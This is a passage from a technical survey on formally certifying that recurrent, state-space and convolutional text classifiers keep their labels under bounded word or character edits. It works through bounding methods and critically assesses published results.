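The norm with index q is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. For the ℓ∞ distance, it is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For the ℓ₂ distance, it is the ordinary length of the coefficient vector. The bound has one such term per word, but if only one word may change, only that word's term remains.

A network with one ReLU unit makes the steps concrete. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + 0.5h₁) and m = h₂ − 0.55. The words have single numbers as embeddings, which lie within 0.4 of 0.2 and of 1.0. The input to the first ReLU is then in [−0.2, 0.6]. For an interval that contains zero, Lin and Hong use two lines with slope u/(u − l), here 0.75x₁ below and 0.75x₁ + 0.15 above. The input to the second ReLU is always positive, so m = x₂ + 0.5h₁ − 0.55. The coefficient of h₁ is positive, and the lower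 line gives

m ≥ x₂ + 0.375x₁ − 0.55

The right-hand side is 0.525 at the original words, and the dual-norm term is 0.4 × (1 + 0.375) = 0.55. The lower limit is therefore 0.525 − 0.55 = −0.025, which is negative, so there is no certificate.

The true minimum is 0.05. The error comes from the lower line, which drops to −0.15 at the left end of the interval even though ReLU is never negative. Interval arithmetic would give exactly 0.05. Linear bounds can therefore be looser than interval bounds, but a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one.

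### Planes for the products in an LSTM

An LSTM computes three products per unit at every time step. The forget gate times the old cell state has the form sigmoid(x)·y. The input gate times the candidate value and the output gate times tanh of the cell state both have the form sigmoid(x)·tanh(y). Each product depends on two variables, so the verifier needs two planes of the form Ax + By + C instead of two lines. One plane lies below the surface and the other above it over the rectangle of possible values of x and y. As before, the backward pass uses the sign of the product's coefficient to choose the bound, then multiplies the coefficient by the chosen plane's slopes, A and B, to get the coefficients of x and y.

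Du, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Cert-RNN*, give a simple rule for a plain product. For the forget gate f in [0.5, 0.9] and the cell state c in [−1, 2] from the previous section, it yields

0.5f + 0.7c − 0.65 ≤ f·c ≤ 0.5f + 0.7c − 0.05

The interval for the same product was [−0.9, 1.8], which is 2.7 wide. The planes are only 0.6 apart, and they preserve the relationship between the product and the cell state. But the lower plane's minimum is −1.1, below the interval's minimum of −0.9, so the planes help only if later steps can use that relationship.

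The plain rule requires bounding the sigmoid and the tanh separately, which adds error. Verifiers differ mainly in how they find planes that bound the whole expression at once.

POPQORN finds each plane by solving an optimisation problem with gradient descent, which it must repeat for every product, unit and time step. On a server with 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours to certify 1,000 images cut into four frames, and a day when they cut them into 14. For an LSTM with 32 units and four frames, the average certified radius was 0.020 under the ℓ∞ distance, while their attack found harmful changes at an average size of 0.255. The true average lies between these two figures, which differ by more than a factor of 12, and the experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from loose bounds and how much from a weak attack.

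**Cert-RNN** carries its bounds forwards in the form of zonotopes. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms:

z = z₀ + α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + α_N e_N,  with every eᵢ between −1 and 1

Quantities that share error terms move together, so the dependence survives. Affine layers lose no precision. At a nonlinear step, two parallel planes with constants C₁ and C₂ enclose the function, and the space between them becomes a new error term:

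f(x, y) = Ax + By + (C₁ + C₂)/2 + e_new (C₂ − C₁)/2

Du and colleagues derive formulas for the planes case by case, with nine cases for sigmoid(x)·tanh(y) and three for sigmoid(x)·y, so their verifier does not have to search for the planes. Their method is somewhat less general than POPQORN, which can tilt the two planes independently, because zonotopes require the planes to be parallel.

The comparison of the two verifiers used handwritten digits and allowed only one frame to change at a time. The radii in the table are averages over correctly classified examples, and all the networks have 32 units.

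| Network | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | POPQORN minutes | Cert-RNN minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN, 2 frames | 0.0084 | 0.0157 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Simple RNN, 7 frames | 0.0027 | 0.0037 | 0.64 | 4.01 |
| LSTM, 1 frame | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 46.78 | 2.66 |
| LSTM, 4 frames | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 551.70 | 29.24 |
| LSTM, 7 frames | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1,522.77 | 90.99 |

The headline result, that Cert-RNN's bounds are 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's, comes from the first row. Across the nine LSTMs tested on digits, the ratio ranged from 1.02 to 1.29. The main gain for LSTMs was speed, since Cert-RNN ran 11 to 21 times faster than POPQORN. On simple RNNs, POPQORN was roughly four to nine times faster than Cert-RNN.

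Du and colleagues attribute the difference in tightness to POPQORN's use of interval arithmetic, which loses correlations. That explanation is incomplete, because POPQORN's final bounds are linear in the inputs and keep correlations. It uses intervals only to decide where to place its lines and planes.

The printed description of Cert-RNN also contains a mistake. The formula for the new zonotope omits the midpoint (C₁ + C₂)/2, and so does the worked example. The example gives a range of 0.99 to 1.37 for the score of one class, but that score is 1 + tanh(3), or about 2.00, on the unaltered input. Restoring the midpoint gives a range of 1.76 to 2.14, and the example still ends in a certificate. The mistake may be only in the text, but if the software contained it too, its certificates would be unsound.

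**PROVER** is the verifier of Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They point out that no closed formula exists for the best planes around an LSTM's products, and that POPQORN's gradient descent comes with no guarantee of finding them. PROVER finds a lower plane as follows:

1. It samples points in the rectangle and evaluates the product at each one.
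2. A linear program finds the plane that stays below all the sampled values with the smallest total gap.
3. The plane may still cut through the surface between samples, so PROVER computes the largest overshoot and lowers the plane by that amount.

The third step ensures that the plane is sound. By Fermat's theorem, a smooth function reaches its extremes either on the edge of a region or where its derivatives are zero, so PROVER only has to check those places. With more samples, the plane approaches the best possible one.

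The best plane, meaning the one with the smallest gap to the surface, does not always give the best limit on the margin. PROVER therefore computes several valid planes for each product and mixes them. A weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, as long as the weights are not negative and add up to one. Gradient descent can then adjust the weights for each input until the lower limit on the margin stops rising. Ryou and colleagues work through a small one-cell example in which the adjusted planes prove the property after the planes with the smallest gap fail to.

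PROVER also bounds the difference between two scores directly. POPQORN bounds each score separately, then compares the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other, even if no single input produces both. Ryou and colleagues evaluated PROVER on images, speech and motion-sensor data, but not on text.

### Splitting a neuron's range

The lines that bound an activation function are loosest when the neuron's input can be either positive or negative. A verifier can split such a case in two, prove the property separately for negative and positive inputs, and issue a certificate if both proofs succeed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the best tools in this annual contest have converged on combining linear bounds with this kind of branching. Lin and Hong (2026) adapt the idea to recurrent networks,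 where a split at an early time step affects the bounds at every later one.

In the one-unit network above, the first ReLU's input x₁ lies in [−0.2, 0.6], and splitting this range at 0 gives two branches. When x₁ ≤ 0, ReLU returns exactly 0, and the margin is at least 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05. When x₁ ≥ 0, ReLU returns exactly x₁, which is at least 0, so the margin is again at least 0.05. The margin is positive in both branches, so the text is certified, which the unsplit bound was too loose to show.

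This works only if the verifier applies the limit x₁ ≥ 0 when it minimises over the inputs. If it allowed x₁ to go down to −0.2 in that branch, the result would be −0.05, which is worse than the result without the split. Lin and Hong's final formula minimises over the whole ball of inputs, so in their method a split probably helps mainly by tightening the lines and intervals at later time steps.

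Each split doubles the number of cases, so the verifier has to choose its neurons carefully. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute ordinary linear bounds, and stop if they already give a certificate.
2. List every neuron, at every time step, whose input interval contains zero.
3. Rank these neurons by SHAP, a method that estimates how much each quantity contributes to a network's output. Lin and Hong use a version based on gradients and measure the contribution to the score of the correct class.
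4. Keep the five highest-ranked neurons and sort them by time step, so that early splits can tighten later bounds.
5. Split the first neuron, recompute the bounds for all later steps in both branches, and check the margin in each.
6. If a branch still fails, split the next neuron on the list, up to a fixed limit.

They allow at most 31 splits, which is the number in a full binary tree of five levels.

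Zero is the natural place to split a ReLU because the function is exactly linear on either side. Tanh and the sigmoid are curved on both sides, so for LSTMs Lin and Hong choose the split point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two halves. They argue that this never loosens the enclosure, since leaving the interval whole is one of the options. That holds for the area, but as with PROVER's planes, a smaller area does not guarantee a tighter bound on the final margin.

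They tested the first 50 inputs of each dataset, increasing the radius ε from 0.005 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001. They tried refinement at the first radius where the ordinary bounds failed. The table shows the results for networks with 32 hidden units. "Strokes" are the pen movements of handwritten digits, and the CIFAR-10 inputs are small photographs cut into sequences.

| Network and data | Time steps | Inputs needing refinement | Inputs recovered |
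|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU RNN, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 47 | 33 |
| Tanh RNN, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 50 | 28 |
| ReLU RNN, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 50 | 17 |
| Tanh RNN, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 50 | 10 |
| ReLU RNN, strokes | 30 | 50 | 24 |
| Tanh RNN, strokes | 30 | 50 | 19 |
| LSTM, digit images | 2 | 34 | 23 |
| LSTM, digit images | 7 | 50 | 8 |

An input counts as recovered if refinement succeeds at the first radius where the ordinary bounds fail. Its certified radius may therefore have grown by only 0.001, and the counts of recovered inputs do not measure how much further it could have grown. Lin and Hong also kept inputs that the network misclassified, so some of the certificates guarantee a stable but wrong label.

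Refinement took longer than computing the ordinary bounds in every setting. It took longer for tanh networks than for ReLU networks, because the verifier must recompute the lines that bound the tanh function in each branch. The time needed for the SHAP ranking grew with the length of the sequence, but the verifier computes the ranking only once per input, and most of the extra time went into checking the branches. With a fixed number of splits, the method removes a smaller share of the total error in wide networks, which have more neurons to choose from.

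### Bounds on derivatives

Another line of work bounds how fast a network's output can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define the Growth Bound Matrix M of a function F by

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ (x)| ≤ Mᵢⱼ  for every x in a region X

If the original and the changed input both lie in X, and so does the straight line between them, then

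|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

For an LSTM cell, Bouri and Saoud differentiate the cell's equations and take the worst case over all permitted inputs. For example, the sensitivity of the hidden state to the old cell state is the output gate times the forget gate times the slope of tanh, so it is always between 0 and 1. During training, they add the sum of M's entries to the loss, which pushes the network towards weaker responses. On IMDB, one pass through the data took 25 seconds for a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, compared with 4 minutes and 53 seconds using interval bound propagation.

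Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit Tᵢⱼₖ on the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slopes themselves change. Their bound is

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

This inequality is correct but can never be tighter than the first-order bound, although they present it as a stronger guarantee. M already bounds the slope everywhere in the region, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and the second sum is never negative.

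A quadratic term would help if the first term used the slope at the original input instead of the worst slope in the region. For F(x) = x² on [−1, 1], with an original input of x = 0.1 and a change of at most 0.1, the worst slope in the region and the second derivative are both 2.

| Bound on the change in F | Value |
|---|---|
| Worst slope only | 0.20 |
| Worst slope plus quadratic term | 0.21 |
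| Slope at x plus quadratic term | 0.03 |
| True largest change | 0.03 |

Penalising T during training could still make a network more robust, because the penalty favours smoother functions. Whether it does is an empirical question, separate from how strong the guarantee is.

For LSTMs, neither bound is yet a certificate for a sentence. The matrix describes how hₜ in a single cell responds to the current word, hₜ₋₁ and cₜ₋₁. A change to an early word alters the states that every later cell receives, so a certificate would have to chain the bounds from cell to cell and compare the accumulated change with the margin. It would also need a similar matrix for cₜ, which the published formula does not include. Bouri and colleagues compute T only for the last cell in each reading direction. For convolutional networks, the matrix covers all the words at once, so no chaining is needed, but the evaluation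 still lacks the comparison with the margin.

Both papers nevertheless report a "certified robust accuracy", which is 84.3 percent on IMDB for the Growth Bound Matrix and 90.7 percent for S-GBT on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics. The results tables list these figures as accuracies under PSO, an attack that searches through combinations of substitutes, so they are not certified accuracies.

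The second figure is also not directly comparable, because Bouri and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts that the network had already classified correctly, while the 2025 paper describes its 1,000 texts only as a random sample. This explains how S-GBT can score higher under attack than on unaltered text, which would be impossible if both scores came from the same texts. Multiplying S-GBT's accuracy under attack by its ordinary accuracy puts the two methods on roughly the same scale. All figures are percentages for the PSO attack.

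| Data and network | Growth Bound Matrix, under attack | S-GBT, ordinary accuracy | S-GBT, under attack as reported | S-GBT, under attack, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 67.3 | 63.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 68.6 | 66.4 | 89.8 | 59.6 |
| IMDB, CNN | 84.3 | 79.4 | 92.3 | 73.3 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.3 | 88.4 | 92.4 | 81.7 |

If the 2025 figures count every sampled text, the reported gain of up to 23.4 points becomes a loss in all four rows.

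### Real numbers and rounded numbers

These derivations all assume exact arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits in the common 32-bit format. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, which differs between processors, so the same network can give slightly different scores for the same text on two machines.

Rounding affects the verifier as well as the network, so a computed lower limit on the margin may be slightly above the true one. A verifier can prevent this by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up at every step. PyRAT, one of the tools in the 2025 competition, is designed to keep its bounds sound in floating-point arithmetic. This guards against rounding errors in calculating the bounds, but it may not account for rounding in the deployed network.

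The competition showed that the difference can change verdicts. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke a property on the machine that found them but not on the machine that checked them. The organisers had not seen this in earlier years, and they scored the contest in two ways. The strict rule required a counterexample to break the property when they ran it again, while the lenient rule allowed it to miss by up to one millionth. NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and PyRAT together had 7 results scored as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample under the strict rule, and 58 under the lenient one.

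A higher count does not prove that these tools are unsound, because under the lenient rule a tool can lose points for correctly proving a property that holds by less than a millionth. But the organisers could not tell such cases from real errors by running the networks. In the longer term, they want tools to produce a proof whenever they report that a property holds, so that a separate program can check it. They also included tests with known answers, such as networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, where any claim of a proof indicates a bug.

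Certified radii are especially vulnerable to rounding errors. At the largest ε that POPQORN or Cert-RNN can certify, the lower bound on the margin may be so close to zero that a small rounding error could make a failed certification appear to succeed. Reporting a slightly smaller radius, or requiring a margin well above the accumulated rounding error, would remove most of this risk with little loss.

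## What happens to the bounds as the text gets longer?

A recurrent network feeds its hidden state back into itself, so any error a verifier makes at one word carries over to the next. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a factor g and adds a new error e. The total levels off at e/(1 − g) if g is below 1 and grows exponentially if g is above 1. After ten words, the total is 12.6e for g = 1.05 and 8.0e for g = 0.95. After 200 words, the totals are about 346,000e and 20e. A test on ten-word synthetic strings could therefore make two verifiers look similar when only one is usable on a film review.

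The bounds already get worse with length in tests on short sequences. Lin and Hong cut digit images into one, two, four or seven pieces and fed them to LSTMs with 32 units. Their ordinary linear bounds failed at some radius up to 0.1 on 16 of 50 images with one piece, 34 with two, and all 50 with four or seven. They attribute the decline to relaxation errors that accumulate over time, but that may be only part of the cause. The attacker may change every piece by up to ε, so more pieces also allow a larger total change, and some of the lost certificates may have been for inputs that really were less robust.

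### Boxes around a rotating state

Xie and Alanwar give a small example in which the true error shrinks at every step while the box grows. The state has two numbers, p and q, which start at 0. Each input x lies between −ε and ε, and the update is

p′ = 0.6p + 0.6q + 0.5x

q′ = −0.6p + 0.6q + 0.5x

Each update multiplies the old state by 0.6·[[1, 1], [−1, 1]], which rotates it by 45 degrees and shrinks it to about 85 percent of its length. The effect of old inputs therefore fades, and the state never gets further than about 4.7ε from zero.

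Interval bound propagation (IBP) ignores the minus sign, because an interval centred on zero is the same after a change of sign. If p and q both lie within r of zero, the new limit is 0.6r + 0.6r + 0.5ε = 1.2r + 0.5ε. Starting from r = 0, this gives 0.5ε, 1.1ε, 1.82ε and, after t steps,

r = 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1)

The error first appears at the second step. After one input, p and q are both 0.5x₁, so they cancel in the formula for q′, and q′ is at most 0.5ε. The box doesn't encode that p and q are equal, so its bound on q′ is 1.1ε.

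The factor of 1.2 also has a geometric explanation. An upright square drawn around a square rotated by 45 degrees must be √2 times as wide. The recurrence multiplies the size of the state by 0.85 and the new box multiplies it by 1.41, for a product of 1.2. Interval analysts call the enlargement from the box the wrapping effect. A disk avoids it because rotation leaves a disk unchanged. The table compares the box and the disk, in multiples of ε.

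| Steps | True limit on p | Disk radius | Box limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 2.61 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 2.51 | 3.77 | 12.98 |
| 50 | 3.03 | 4.67 | 22,749 |

The box bound is tighter than the disk bound for the first two steps but useless by the fiftieth, so a comparison on very short sequences would rank the two methods incorrectly for long ones.

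### Which recurrences a box can follow

Whether boxes grow like this depends on how the network updates its state. In Mamba and in minGRU, a simplified gated network, each number in the state has its own update:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ,  with aₜ between 0 and 1

Each number in the network's state is called a channel, and each step changes its value from h to aₜh + uₜ. The network computes aₜ and uₜ from the current word and a few words before it, not from the old state. Channels do not mix within this update and aₜ is positive, so the largest old value always leads to the largest new one. If h lies in [1, 2], aₜ in [0.5, 0.8] and uₜ in [0, 0.1], the new value lies in [0.5, 1.7], and both ends are reachable. Repeating the step a thousand times adds no further error.

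This holds only once the intervals for a and u are given, and computing them can lose a lot of precision. The same word determines both a and u, but the box lets them vary separately. The looseness of at least 508 that Xie and Alanwar found in ordinarily trained models comes from such losses, but it did not build up with length. When they lengthened the text in front of a review from 256 to 4,096 tokens, looseness changed by a factor of between 0.69 and 1.06 in all ten models of this type. No theorem predicts this stability in networks with more than one layer.

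Other state-space models use complex numbers, so each channel is a pair of numbers that rotates as it shrinks, as in the example above. Xie and Alanwar trained two such models on IMDB and bounded each with boxes and with disks. In 86 to 87 percent of the channels, a box would grow or stay the same size. On the review alone, the box bounds already overstated the model's sensitivity by a factor of more than 10⁶⁵. With disks, the factor stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length. Disks work here because the rotation is the same for every input. If the rotation depended on the input, as Mamba's updates do, there would be no fixed limit on how much precision the disk bounds could lose over time.

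LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM) are harder to bound because their gates depend on the previous hidden state. Each unit can therefore raise or lower any other. IBP again treats these opposing effects as if they added up, so the computed interval can widen even when the true range of hidden states shrinks.

Xie and Alanwar prove that this can happen by building an LSTM with two units, constant gates and the rotation matrix from the example. Any two states it can reach are at most about 9.3ε apart. For every ε above zero, the box still grows until tanh stops it at a width of at least 0.94, almost half of a hidden unit's range of −1 to 1. The box reaches half its final width after 14 steps for ε = 0.01, 39 steps for ε = 0.0001 and 90 steps for ε = 10⁻⁸. Making the perturbation a hundred times smaller delays the failure by only about 25 words. The synthetic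 sequences of Jia and colleagues have at most ten words, so they would end before the failure showed.

Trained LSTMs and GRUs behaved similarly. On the median review, the true effect of a small change shrank with each word, while the interval bound on that effect grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per word.

### One changed word in a film review

To measure the effect of distance, Xie and Alanwar trained networks with two layers of width 64 on IMDB reviews cut off at 512 tokens. They placed 1,024 tokens of licence text before each review and searched for the largest change to one word's embedding that they could certify. They repeated this with the word at different distances from the end, on 200 reviews for each of three training runs.

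On LSTMs and GRUs, interval bound propagation (IBP) certified a much smaller radius for words further from the end of a review. At 16 words from the end, the median radius was at most 0.00012 times the radius for a word right next to the end. At 128 words or more, IBP certified no review at any radius.

With tighter methods, the radius shrank less with distance. The zonotopes described in the previous section track shared error terms, but the number of terms grows with the text, so a verifier has to merge some of them. With a budget of 2,048 terms, the radius for most reviews stayed at or above a tenth of the adjacent-word radius up to 128 words back on the GRU and 512 on the LSTM. At 1,024 words, this was true of no GRU reviews and 14 to 58.5 percent of LSTM reviews, below the 80 percent that Xie and Alanwar had predicted. They also varied the budget for one training run of each network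 and found that a larger budget increased the distance over which the radius stayed above this threshold.

CROWN, which uses linear relaxations throughout the network, kept at least a tenth of the adjacent-word radius at 64 words back on all 20 reviews tested per network. CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the quantities inside the network, certified none at that distance. The intervals therefore caused the collapse. But CROWN took 160 to 181 seconds per bound, so a 20-step binary search would take almost an hour for one word of one review.

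On Mamba, the certified radius from IBP was 9.7 to 18 times larger for a word 1,024 tokens back than for the adjacent word, because distant words had less influence on the result.

Xie and Alanwar had predicted that looseness on LSTMs and GRUs would grow at least tenfold between 256 and 4,096 tokens of added context. In these experiments it hardly grew, because the boxes had already reached their maximum size within the review itself, even at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. A flat curve can mean either that the bounds are stable or that they failed long before the first measurement, so the share of certified texts has to be reported with it.

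All these LSTMs and GRUs had ordinary rather than certified training. Jia and colleagues used certified training for their LSTM and could certify it on most IMDB reviews, so this training can keep the bounds from collapsing over the length of a review. Presumably it favours recurrent weights that still contract when replaced by their absolute values.

### Replacing the sequence with an invariant

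Verification also takes more computation as the text gets longer. Complete verifiers for recurrent networks usually work on the unrolled network, so their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of time steps. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids unrolling for networks with ReLU activations by searching for an invariant, a statement about the stored state that is true at the start and remains true after every step.

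Their introductory example has one unit, hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with inputs between −3 and 3. The task is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The proposed invariant is that the stored value at step t is at most 3(t − 1).

1. At step 1 the stored value is 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If it holds at step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is what the invariant requires at step t + 1.
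3. The output at step t is then at most 3t, so it never exceeds 15 in five steps.

An ordinary verifier can check the second and third statements on a single copy of the network, with the time t as an extra input. The program finds the slope, here 3, by trial and error. If the verifier cannot prove the invariant, the slope is too small. If the invariant holds but does not imply the desired property, the slope is too large. With several units in a layer, the slopes depend on each other, so an optimisation program has to choose them together.

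On a small speaker-recognition network, Jacoby and colleagues solved a query with 180 time steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. On six larger networks, they proved 67 percent of 2,850 queries with up to 20 steps. The inputs were less demanding than real speech because each was a random vector repeated at every time step. Each query also tried to rule out only the second most likely speaker.

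The approach also loses precision as the text gets longer. Suppose a unit computes hₜ = ReLU(0.9hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) with inputs between −1 and 1. Its value can never exceed 10, but the tightest upper bound of the form α(t − 1) has α = 1, which allows values up to 179 at step 180. Jacoby and colleagues also found that they could generally prove fewer queries as the number of steps rose. Their method requires a maximum number of steps to be set in advance, and they left LSTMs and GRUs to later work.

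### A bound for any number of repetitions

For Mamba and minGRU, Xie and Alanwar use an invariant that stays the same size over time. Suppose a channel has a in [0.88, 0.92] and u in [0.09, 0.11] at every step. Write each interval as a centre and a radius, so that a is 0.9 ± 0.02 and u is 0.1 ± 0.01. The state's interval then settles at

centre = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1

radius = (0.02 × 1 + 0.01) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.375

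Once the state is in [0.625, 1.375], no permitted input can move it out. The same calculation works for a passage of many words repeated indefinitely, and the amount of computation does not depend on the number of repetitions.

This interval describes only the limit. The network's state starts at 0, outside the interval, so the result does not cover any finite text. To cover every number of repetitions, including none, the verifier has to enclose the whole path from 0 to the limit, which is a much larger region. For ordinarily trained models of this type, with a perturbation of only 10⁻⁸, Xie and Alanwar certified 84 to 93.5 percent of reviews in the limit, but at most 0.5 percent when the certificate had to hold for every number of repetitions.

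### Why training on short texts can miss slow channels

Certified training narrows the bounds on the training texts, which have a limited length. Mamba and minGRU networks can have narrow bounds on these texts without being robust on longer ones.

A channel that keeps a fraction a of its state at each step has a memory of about 1/(1 − a) tokens, called its time constant. In these designs, the same gate sets how much of the old state to keep and how much new input to admit, so the new input is multiplied by roughly 1 − a. If the uncertainty in that input before scaling is g at every step, the uncertainty in the state after n tokens is

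g(1 − aⁿ)

After 512 tokens, the uncertainty is 99 percent of g when a = 0.99 (a time constant of 100 tokens), but only 5 percent of g when a = 0.9999 (a time constant of 10,000 tokens). As the text grows without limit, the uncertainty approaches g in both cases. Slowing the channel down therefore almost removes it from the training loss but does not reduce its effect on a very long text.

Xie and Alanwar's first training study was consistent with this. They had predicted that certificates from ordinary certified training would carry over to contexts of unlimited length, but the Mamba and minGRU models lost theirs. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was only 62 to 68 percent, and they stopped the study. Resetting the channels with time constants above 512 tokens fixed most of the failures caused by wide bounds.

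But slow channels are not inevitable. In a second study, which changed only the training schedule to a more gradual one, Mamba kept 78.5 percent of its certificates in the infinite limit. Xie and Alanwar also trained a version of a third type of network that could in theory hide slow channels in the same way, but none developed, and its longest time constant was about 275 tokens. The loss allows hidden slow channels, but whether training produces them seems to depend on the network's design and the training schedule.

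### What the certified models remember

The second study tested two remedies. One adds a loss computed from the bound for every number of repetitions, and the other caps the time constants. The repeated passage is 1,024 tokens of licence text. The attacker may replace any word in the review or the passage with one of up to eight neighbours, and may edit each copy of the passage differently.

With both remedies and a cap of 512 tokens, the minGRU-type model classified 83.7 percent of unaltered reviews correctly. It was certified for every number of copies on 72.2 percent of reviews, 2.8 points fewer than for the review alone. With the gradual schedule alone, that share was 11.1 percent, and accuracy on unaltered reviews was about the same. The remedies worked less well for Mamba, whose accuracy fell below 78 percent in two of the three training runs.

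Xie and Alanwar then tested how long these models retain information about a review. They placed neutral text after the review and measured how much more accurate the model was than a baseline based on a different review. The table gives averages over three training runs of the minGRU-type model, and its last three columns show this advantage in percentage points.

| Training | Certified for every number of copies | After 256 words | After 1,024 words | After 4,096 words |
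|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual schedule only | 11.1% | 24.8 | 15.4 | 4.6 |
| Cap of 2,048 tokens | 35.6% | 21.8 | 10.1 | 0.6 |
| Cap of 512 tokens | 62.5% | 20.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Cap of 128 tokens | 67.3% | 14.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Added loss, no cap | 71.9% | 19.3 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Added loss and cap of 512 tokens | 72.2% | 18.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

All the models that could be certified on most reviews had lost the information from the review after 4,096 words. This loss makes certification easier, because a model that quickly loses information about the licence text is also insensitive to changes in it. With a cap of 512 tokens, each channel keeps at most 14 percent of its state over one copy of the passage, so even infinitely many copies can widen its interval to only about 1.16 times the width after one copy. The certificate formally covers unlimited text, but it guarantees little more than a certificate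 for a single copy.

Forgetting does little harm on IMDB, where the review comes last and the model makes its prediction immediately afterward. It would matter for a task in which the decisive words come early, and Xie and Alanwar test that case with a separate synthetic memory task.

The certificates also cover only repeated text. Xie and Alanwar tried to certify the same minGRU-type model for every context made from a small set of neutral words. They succeeded on 75.7 percent of reviews when the set had one word, repeated any number of times, but on none when it had eight words in any order.

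In these models, no method could certify both positive and negative reviews against unlimited text added after the review. As the added text grows, the model's state converges to a value that does not depend on the review, so positive and negative reviews eventually receive the same label. A certificate can therefore cover added text only up to some maximum length, which must be short enough that the state still depends on the review.

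## How are convolutional networks, transformers and large language models certified?

Convolutional networks and transformers have no running state, so a verifier's errors accumulate across layers rather than from word to word. For a convolutional network, a single number can bound the effect of any one edit. Transformers need more complex bounds, which so far work only on small models. For larger models, researchers usually certify a vote among the network's predictions on randomly altered copies of the text, and leave the network itself unverified.

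### Lipschitz bounds for character edits

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change. If no single edit can move a classifier's margin by more than G, then a text with margin m keeps its label under any k edits with kG < m. The verifier needs to run the network only once to get m, and can then use G to calculate the largest such k.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) applies this idea to convolutional classifiers that process text one character at a time. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. The paper's method, LipsLev, is therefore meant to cover edits that change the length of a text, which boxes around fixed positions cannot.

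Inside the network, however, the text is a sequence of vectors, and counting edits no longer makes sense. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the ERP distance, an edit distance for vectors. It pairs up the vectors of two sequences in order and may leave some unpaired. Each pair adds the distance between its two vectors, each unpaired vector adds its own length, and the ERP distance is the smallest possible total. Suppose the letters a and b have the embeddings 0.3 and 0.5. The ERP distance between "ab" and "b" is then 0.3, because the two b's can be paired and only the a is left over.

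The constant G is a product of one factor per layer:

- For the embedding layer, M(E) is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. In the example it is 0.9.
- A convolutional layer with a window of q characters has q weight matrices K₁, …, K_q, one for each place in the window. Its factor is M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖, because each character appears in q windows, once at each place.
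- ReLU never increases distances, so its factor is 1.
- The last layer adds up the outputs of all windows and multiplies the sum by the class weights. Its factor is the norm of the difference between the weights of the two classes.

Ordinary training makes this product too large to be useful. On SST-2, a network trained this way had 87.2 percent accuracy and a constant of 129, and LipsLev certified none of the sentences. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its own factor during training, which keeps G at or below 1. In the same experiment, this lowered accuracy to 66.6 percent, compared with 55.7 percent for always guessing the more common class.

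The table shows results for the norm that worked best for LipsLev at one edit. All figures are percentages, and the fake-news figures come from only 50 texts.

| Data | Accuracy | Robust to 1 edit (exhaustive check) | IBP, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 1.83 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 | 5.90 |
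| Fake news | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 75.33 |

For one edit, the exhaustive check gives the exact answer in about 29 seconds per AG News text, while LipsLev takes a hundredth of a second. LipsLev's main contribution is at two edits, where the exhaustive check ran out of time and the LipsLev paper's version of IBP does not apply.

Longer texts were easier to certify. The certified AG News texts averaged 259 characters and the others 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that this is because one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. The network's design may also contribute. It sums outputs over all windows, so the margin can grow with the text while G stays the same. LSTM bounds, by contrast, loosen with length. Tests on short synthetic strings would therefore tend to understate how well LipsLev performs on long texts and overstate how well an LSTM verifier does.

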